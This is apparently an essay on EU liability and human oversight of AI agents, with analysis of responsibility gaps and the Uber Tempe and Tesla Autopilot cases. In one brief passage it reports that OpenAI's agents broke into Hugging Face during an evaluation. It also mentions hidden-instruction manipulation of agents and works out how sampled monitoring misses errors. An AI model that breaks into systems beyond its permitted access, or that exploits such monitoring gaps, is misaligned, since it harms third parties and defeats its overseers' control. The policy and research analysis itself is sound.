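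The user might also have a claim under the product directive, though this is less certain. Software is a product under the directive but information is not, and the company would argue that the chatbot's answer is information, like a page in a mushroom guide. She could reply that the answer didn't exist until the software ran, and that the directive recognises that software can cause damage through its execution. If the chatbot instead invents a criminal record for a stranger, the product directive doesn't cover the damage to his reputation. He would have to rely on national law or on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation.

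Lagodinsky's claim is more persuasive as a complaint that the law is uncertain. No EU liability rule makes clear in advance who pays for a chatbot's false statement, and a victim may have to prove that a company was careless without having seen its records. Who pays may also differ between countries. Bertolini notes that Germany already has legislation on automated driving, and that Italy was considering a bill on AI when he wrote.

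The dispute returned in October 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP, wants a new European approach to liability because the withdrawal left gaps and responsibility is hard to assign along the value chain. Axel Voss, the MEP who drafted Parliament's 2020 report, also sees gaps in the law.

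Stanciuc reports that at a debate in Parliament on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent changes to the AI Act, answered that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Like Virkkunen's defence, her answer is about preventing harm and leaves open who compensates a victim when prevention fails. Opponents of a new law would do better to point to the product directive and national law, which provide for compensation, though unevenly.

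The supporters' best-known comparison has a similar weakness. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The revised directive already treats AI software like the charger when it causes physical injuries. But unlike a charger, AI software can also reject a job application or lose someone's savings, and the directive doesn't cover those losses.

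Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover the testing and development of AI has a stronger basis. A manufacturer can escape liability under the product directive by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could argue that it has done neither with a model it is still testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

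## Human supervision and how it weakens as systems act more on their own

A pedestrian hit by a robot can get compensation under product liability law even if nobody was watching the robot. The AI Act aims to prevent such injuries, partly by requiring human oversight, which means that a person can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. How much harm that person can prevent depends on when they find out what the system is doing.

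### From approving actions to reading results

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from a human "on the loop", who only supervises the system as a whole. Some users supervise even less, giving an AI agent a goal and then reading the results.

Suppose the delivery firm uses an AI agent to handle complaints about missing groceries. At first, an employee approves every refund. After a few months, the firm lets the agent pay refunds without approval, while the employee watches on a screen and can stop the agent. A year later, a manager tells the agent to keep customers satisfied with a budget of €20,000 a month and reads a report at the end of each month.

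| What the person does | What she knows | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The refund the agent proposes and any reasons it displays | Any refund, before the agent pays it |
| Watches and can intervene | Recent refunds and any alerts | Later refunds, if she notices a problem in time |
| Sets goals and reads results | The goal and a summary of the month | Next month's refunds |

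One agent can combine all three arrangements. It might pay €10 refunds unsupervised and ask for approval above €200. Hacker and Holweg note that the software coordinating several agents can pause for human approval when the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low. This saves the employee a lot of time, but she sees only the cases the software rates as risky or doubtful, so she would miss a small refund that the agent got wrong with high confidence.

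### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also quotes requirements that overseers be able to override or reverse an output and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

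A system can meet these requirements without anyone approving its individual actions. But Article 14 requires approval for certain biometric identifications, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. According to the online guide *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. If each would notice 70 percent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would notice 91 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same blurry images can mislead both people. Where lawmakers consider the double check disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities.

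Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Authority can matter as much as training. A supervisor with a stop button has little real authority if the delivery firm docks her pay whenever a robot is late.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the deployer's duties too light, because the deployer is closest to what the system does. They argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't have to implement them. They probably understate the duty, because Article 26 also obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions allow one person to watch at most five robots, a firm that assigns her twenty is not following them. But how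 much oversight this duty requires then depends largely on the instructions, and a company that wants to sell robots has little reason to write demanding ones.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also points out that authorities still have no clear standard for judging whether oversight is "effective", or whether an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that an employee attended a course, but would need a test to find out whether the employee would press the button in time.

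### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The EU's main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to apply the rules.

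Some systems will remain exempt after the deadline. For example, a provider that lawfully puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

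The European Union also weakened a related duty that was already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Many agents will remain outside Articles 14 and 26 even after 2028, because the articles cover only high-risk systems. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Companies often can't be sure how a system should be classified. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an appliedAI Initiative study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI.

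### Rules for supervising autonomous machines

A delivery robot probably counts as machinery, so the more important law for its supervisor is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 2027. Under its new requirements, an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, describes this requirement as a way to stop mobile machinery safely from a distance.

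These rules concern the machine's functions and don't limit how many machines one person may watch. The remote supervisor who was watching twenty robots and had a second and a half to react could therefore have had all the equipment the law requires.

The July amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. It instead told the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so the robot maker would have to make supervision possible. But Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, so the amendment does not require a matching rule that the delivery firm assign someone competent to supervise. Workplace safety law may fill part of this gap.

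### Why people miss errors

Supervising automated systems was difficult long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. People watching for rare problems lose concentration after about half an hour. They also lose skills that they no longer practise but would need in an emergency. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person, the operator can't check each one as it happens.

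In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green also warned that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable merely because a human is present.

AI agents add to these problems. Kolt (2026), who compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf, doubts that monitoring will work when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. An agent can also create further agents to help with a task, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that it can create more of them than any responsible person could review. Opacity also slows each check. For example, an employee who reads "refund €45, item missing" can't tell whether the agent looked at the delivery photograph or just believed the customer.

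Training does not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan who had trained in the use of AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average score was about 85 percent with correct advice and 73 percent with the flawed advice. The trial was small, and its score measured the quality of the doctors' diagnoses rather than the share of errors they caught. But the doctors had the kind of competence and training that Article 26 asks for.

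Using AI may also erode the skills people need to supervise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. If the rest is loss of skill, the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas themselves, which they would need to do to notice those the AI missed.

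Usage data suggest that people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work, which may be sensible for code that they can test afterwards. The figures don't show how many errors either group missed.

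Requests for approval don't guarantee much attention. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Most of them may well have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Companies may be adopting agents faster than they are preparing to supervise them. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 75 percent of organisations intended to deploy agents by 2028, but only 21 percent had a mature framework for governing them.

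### How many errors one person can catch

Suppose the refund agent takes 600 actions an hour and the employee needs 30 seconds to check one. She can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of the total. If she picks actions at random and notices 70 percent of the errors in those she checks, she catches 14 percent of all errors. If the agent gets 2 percent of its actions wrong, it makes 12 errors an hour and she misses about 10 of them.

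The table compares this with other ways of organising the work, on the assumption that she always notices 70 percent of the errors in front of her. That is a generous rate for someone who does this all day.

| Arrangement | Actions per hour | Share checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee checks at random | 600 | 20% | 14% |
| Five employees check everything | 600 | 100% | 70% |
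| The agent waits for one employee's approval | 120 | 100% | 70% |
| Software picks the riskiest fifth, which contains 80% of errors | 600 | 20% | 56% |
| One employee checks ten agents at random | 6,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

Waiting for approval makes the agent five times slower, and hiring five employees may cost more than the agent saves. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that effective oversight of agents in general can be so burdensome that it removes the main reason for using them. A firm under pressure to cut costs will probably prefer to have one person check a small share of the agent's work.

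Software that selects risky actions for review is the most cost-effective aid and lets one employee catch four times as many errors. Hacker and Holweg also expect deployers to need partly automated monitoring, because a person can't follow an agent that makes decisions quickly and in parallel. But the employee never sees the 20 percent of errors that the software classifies as safe, however carefully she works. If the software and the agent rely on the same model, they may well miss the same errors.

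Noticing an error is also less useful after the system has acted. The firm can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend a message accusing her of fraud. The employee may still get the blame for both kinds of error, even when she had no time to check for them.

### Does control move to the developer?

One reply to this loss of control is in Recital 10 of the European Parliament's 2020 draft law, which describes the growing influence of whoever defines and updates an autonomous system. On this view, the firm's employee may no longer control individual refunds, but the companies behind the agent control what it can do.

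Developers can limit what an agent is able to do, for example by capping the size of refunds and keeping it out of the payroll system. Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software engineering already addresses several fears about agents, particularly through client-server architecture, in which one program has to request data or services from another. Desai considers such constraints arguably stronger than the law's means of disciplining human agents. A payment server can refuse any refund above €50, whereas a dishonest clerk can empty the till and be dismissed only afterwards. But the server may belong to a bank, which then holds this control even though it neither built the agent nor chose to use it.

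The argument also depends on what developers can foresee. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the month, the business had lost money. Anthropic had developed the model and was also running the trial, so hardly anyone was better placed to foresee these mistakes.

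Months later, Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Claude did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic could correct problems it had already seen, but the improvements did not reliably extend to a new group of users.

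A defender of recital 10 can reply that nobody has to foresee the live fish, because a daily spending limit of $100 would have contained the loss whatever the agent bought. This argument works for harms that a developer can limit with a number, such as a cap on spending or on a robot's speed. It works much less well for a false accusation in an email, because no simple limit separates a false accusation from a legitimate complaint.

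The company that defines an agent may also know too little about its parts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's provider needs detailed information about the underlying model to help users interpret its output and detect failures, but the AI Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough. Hacker and Holweg add that an agent may pursue a purpose its provider never anticipated, one the original training and test data no longer suit.

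Recital 10 therefore gives a good reason to make developers and backend operators pay for harm, since their decisions affect every copy of a system. But it doesn't show that anyone was supervising when the harm occurred. For example, a developer who set a refund limit in March was not watching the agent in June and usually could not have stopped a particular refund.

### Proposals for supervising agents

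Since nobody can watch every action, proposals for agents mainly try to make occasional checks more reliable or to restrict what an agent can do without human involvement. Hacker and Holweg want binding rules or guidance on how often deployers must review autonomous agents in high-risk uses. A review protocol would set minimum intervals, define what the reviewer examines, and require a written record of the results.

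Scheduled reviews are better at revealing a bad system than at stopping individual errors. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour around the clock takes 14,400 a day. An employee who spends an hour a day checking 120 of them at random sees less than 1 percent. If 2 percent of the actions are wrong, she still has about an 82 percent chance of noticing at least one error that day, and the firm can then investigate. But if a disastrous error occurs once in 10,000 actions, her chance of noticing one that day is below 1 percent, even though the agent makes more than one a day on average. Scheduled reviews therefore suit frequent, minor errors much better than rare, serious ones.

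Hacker and Holweg would also shift oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among agents and coordinates them. *Law at the Speed of AI* has a similar design, in which the responsible person deals with one coordinating agent. Each agent beneath it carries a digital credential that proves what it may do, and these permissions can't exceed a set ceiling. The system records each agent's acts where the responsible person can see them. This makes a large group of agents manageable, but the ceiling has to cover the group as a whole, because fifty sub-agents that may each spend €1,000 can together spend €50,000.

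*Law at the Speed of AI* also criticises approvals given in workplace chat, because their legal effect is uncertain and they make weaker evidence. It proposes a formal channel that sends the approver a record of each decision taken under her approval. Seeing what followed from her approval could make her approve less automatically, though she would also have more to read.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority that would let outsiders, such as a shop or bank, check when and under what conditions an agent may act for someone. The bank could then refuse a payment the customer had not authorised, even if the customer was asleep, but the credential would not show whether an authorised payment was foolish.

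Stop buttons and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, are less dependable for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its trigger in advance, which is often impossible in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and an agent may already have done something irreversible. Article 14 assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it, which Gardhouse and colleagues call naive. The assumption is more reasonable for a delivery robot, which can usually stop at the kerb, than for an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to another bank.

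This makes it attractive to bar AI agents from some acts. Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of transactions that such agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with heightened safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a threshold such as €1 million. German law already denies a human general agent the authority to sell the principal's entire business. One reason to extend such limits to software is that outsiders can manipulate an AI agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

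The list would protect companies from the largest mistakes while taking little of anyone's time. It would not stop the refund agent from paying out €50 six hundred times an hour, because each payment would be far below the threshold. The proposal also concerns contracts, so it would not help a pedestrian injured by a robot.

For ordinary transactions, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system of staged authorisation. The company using an agent would choose a standard level of authority and display it as a colour for people and as machine-readable data for other agents. Hacker and Holweg apply this to a case where a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. If the chatbot had displayed authority to sell tickets but not to grant discounts, any discount it promised would have been void.

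The system would make an agent's limits clear before anyone relies on it, but it would also move some losses from the company to its customers. A grieving passenger may not notice a coloured symbol, or know that it overrides what the chatbot has just told her. The proposal is more convincing between businesses, whose software can check the level every time. Otherwise, Hacker and Holweg would generally hold the company to what its agent agreed, even if no human had reviewed it.

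Gardhouse and colleagues focus on the institutions around the agent. They criticise rules that assess a model or system as a fixed object, because many risks arise only once people use it. They also note that the code of practice for the most capable models doesn't discuss specific measures against loss of control, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops. They consider regulators' intermittent checks inadequate for agents and argue that authorities need better tools to monitor agents and intervene. But the regulator would face the employee's problem on a much larger scale, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that governments already struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

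Green's alternative would require evidence that human supervision works before anyone relies on it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit it to democratic review. A full public review would be excessive for grocery refunds, but the delivery firm could still test its supervision. It could plant errors among the agent's actions and count how many the employee catches, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

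## Whether the human who remains deserves the blame

If a test with planted errors shows that even an attentive employee catches only half of them, the firm can hardly blame her for missing the next error. Someone else might deserve the blame, such as the manager who gave her too much to watch. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for certain harms. Strict liability can still make a company pay in these cases, but the payment doesn't show that anyone did wrong.

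### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn while in use break the usual connection between control and responsibility. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
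2. Some machines change their own behaviour as they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
3. Some of that behaviour causes harm.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

Matthias explains that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. But no manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog Aibo that discovers galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The parents only switched the robot on, and the maker never taught it to gallop.

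Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker may be able to prove that the lift's overall performance will approach the best possible, but can't predict what it will do on a particular morning.

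The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "nobody could predict this accident" to "nobody knew enough to be responsible for it". He dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But knowing the size of a risk can be enough for blame. If Sony knew that one in a thousand galloping robot dogs would injure a child, it would know enough to deserve blame for selling them as toys. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. His argument is much stronger when the maker tested carefully and had no reason to expect a serious risk.

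Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion from a machine's independence. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks the commanding officer still isn't responsible in the way that someone who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that go astray. He argues that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its decision without determining it. The aircraft can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

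Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply to him, since most people would put the most blame on the commander who sent the children into battle. Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of using children but not of each killing they commit. But his argument applies only to machines with substantial independence, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. A delivery robot that chooses its own way around a parked van also lacks that independence, because it is still doing the task the firm gave it.

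### The wish to punish

Victims may want compensation, and they may also want someone to suffer for what happened. Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that lawyers can close gaps in compensation fairly easily, through strict liability or public insurance, but that gaps in punishment are harder to close. He cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even when they lost something by doing so, and matched the punishment to how blameworthy the rule-breaker was.

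Danaher thinks that punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The programmers of a robot that learned something unexpected usually meet none of these conditions, and a large team shares whatever blame remains, so each member bears little of it. As robots cause more harm, people will therefore look for someone to punish and often find nobody who deserves it.

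Danaher acknowledges that someone who believes in punishing only the guilty might see no gap here, because no guilty person has escaped punishment. He worries that people who still want to punish someone may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also thinks opponents of retribution could use the situation to argue for a legal system more concerned with reducing harm.

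Companies could exploit the wish to punish. Danaher describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In another study, people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to build robots that look human and don't explain what they are doing.

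### Replies to the gap

One reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine can deserve blame for that choice, even if nobody could foresee the accident. The delivery firm could know that robots sometimes fail at crossings without knowing that its robot would fail at that one. A related argument is that a robot has no right of its own to use the pavement, so it can travel only under the firm's right, and the firm accepted the responsibility that comes with that right before the robot set out.

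But how much blame the choice deserves depends on how reasonable it was. If the firm tested its robots well, hired enough supervisors and had good reason to expect fewer injuries than bicycle couriers would cause, sending them out was reasonable, and one broken wrist doesn't change that. Danaher rejects the suggestion that releasing any autonomous machine capable of harm is grossly negligent, because it is unfair to designers who could not have expected what their machine did. The reply therefore justifies blaming someone for a reckless launch but not for a careful one. That seems right to me by ordinary standards of fairness, but anyone who gives this reply must then accept that some harms are nobody's fault.

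According to *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020), the philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks these machines act together with people and under human direction, not independently. Nyholm compares the person and the machine to an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Similarly, someone who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for a joint activity in which the car does most of the driving. If the maker monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the maker thinks it should, the maker is responsible.

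Köhler objects that acting together requires a shared intention. Even the account most favourable to Nyholm, by the philosopher Michael Bratman, requires each party to intend that they do something together, to fit its plans to the other's, and to share the knowledge that both are doing so. A car can take its passenger to an address without any intention about what the two of them do together.

Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in these cases, but argues instead that this person is responsible because they are using the machine as an instrument. People already use animals this way. A police dog trainer has to train the dogs well, make sure their handlers can control them, and warn of the risks. If the trainer neglects these duties and a dog bites a bystander, the trainer is responsible. Developers of AI systems would have stricter duties, because they have much more control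 over what they build than a breeder has over a dog.

The dog comparison is more useful than the bank robbery because it indicates what an investigator should look for, such as poor training or a missing warning. But the dog could still bite someone even if neither the trainer nor the handler did anything wrong. Nyholm's view also depends on the human's ability to direct the machine, but people who supervise automated systems often miss errors.

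Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because holding someone responsible is a flexible process that can include new technologies. People respond to wrongdoing in many ways besides punishment, such as by demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour. The delivery firm could examine the robot's logs, retrain it and keep it off the streets until it improved. This is a sensible way to prevent another accident, but it may not satisfy someone who believes she was wronged. Sparrow gives the example of a grieving relative who asks whether a machine has suffered enough for a death. Explaining that the machine's gears had friction because nobody had oiled them would not help the relative.

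In 2022, Peter Königs doubted that anyone had clearly shown when responsibility gaps arise, or that they would matter much if they did. One of Matthias's examples supports Königs. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. If people can accept this for a Mars vehicle, they can perhaps accept it for some delivery robots, as long as injured people receive compensation and companies still have a reason to be careful.

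The best objection to Königs is Danaher's, because scapegoating is a bad consequence that neither compensation nor safety incentives remove. But the objection depends on how people react to a responsibility gap. If they could accept that some robot accidents are nobody's fault, as they do with some falling trees, much of the problem would disappear.

A person can also take responsibility without having done anything wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death than any bystander would, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. The head of the delivery firm could visit the pedestrian, explain what happened, apologise and change the robots' routes. A general could go further and agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

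This reply works well for explanations, apologies and repairs, which are often what a victim wants. It doesn't work for punishment, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, just as a volunteer can't serve a burglar's prison sentence. The problem is worse if the law makes someone take the blame. Danaher discusses a proposal to treat the senior managers of robot companies like military commanders, who answer for their troops' crimes. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

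None of these replies shows that someone is guilty in every accident. Together they make the responsibility gap much narrower than Matthias suggested, because most accidents involve earlier choices that someone can assess. But people may not assess those choices, particularly when there is a more obvious person to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this more obvious person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little control over.

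Her examples include the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. Public accounts that focused on the pilots' errors gave this less attention.

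It is clearer that the remote supervisor of the delivery robot does not deserve the blame, because she had only a second and a half to react. If the firm dismissed her for failing to press the stop button, it could tell customers that it had dealt with the problem, without explaining why it had given her twenty robots to watch.

The concept is easy to overuse, though. An operator who had too little control to deserve all the blame may still deserve some of it. If she neglected her job, her employer's wrongdoing does not by itself make her innocent.

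### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed the system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the system was driving. Months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of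 people in each test car from two to one.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The phone was streaming a television programme, although her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had cameras on its drivers but rarely checked the footage.

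Vasquez therefore had a much better chance of preventing the accident than the supervisor with a second and a half, and it is reasonable to think she deserved some blame. But Uber's managers should have expected an operator's attention to wander when she was alone in a car that nearly always drove itself. They had months to consider this risk and could have reduced it in every test car.

The legal consequences were uneven. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, the only person charged, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

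Meanwhile, some people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation for Herzberg's death, much as Danaher had feared.

The prosecutor's decision doesn't show that Uber's managers were blameless. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular defendant, which is easier to find against a driver recorded on video than against managers who made a series of decisions about staffing and software. Vasquez's plea also doesn't settle how blame should be divided, because the court only had to decide whether to accept it and how to sentence her.

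### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury in Miami divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

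In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together these sums are about a third of the total losses, which were about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

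More than four-fifths of the damages against Tesla are therefore punitive. Florida generally allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is close to Danaher's standard for deserving punishment. The jury found a target for retribution where he expected people to struggle to find one, though it was a company rather than a person. The case also doesn't fit Matthias's argument well, because it was possible to foresee that a driver might rely too much on Autopilot and look away without predicting what a learning machine would learn.

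In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that the jury blamed the wrong party. McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The plaintiffs said the car should also have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that these safeguards were not customary in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary dangers and cause other collisions.

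The point about the accelerator is a good reason to give McGee most of the responsibility, as the jury did. The point about custom is weaker, because a whole industry can be careless at once. One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Limiting where Autopilot works would not have made the car brake for imaginary obstacles. It might have made the car less convenient, but the jury could weigh that against the danger.

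Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce what Tesla owes to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), in July.

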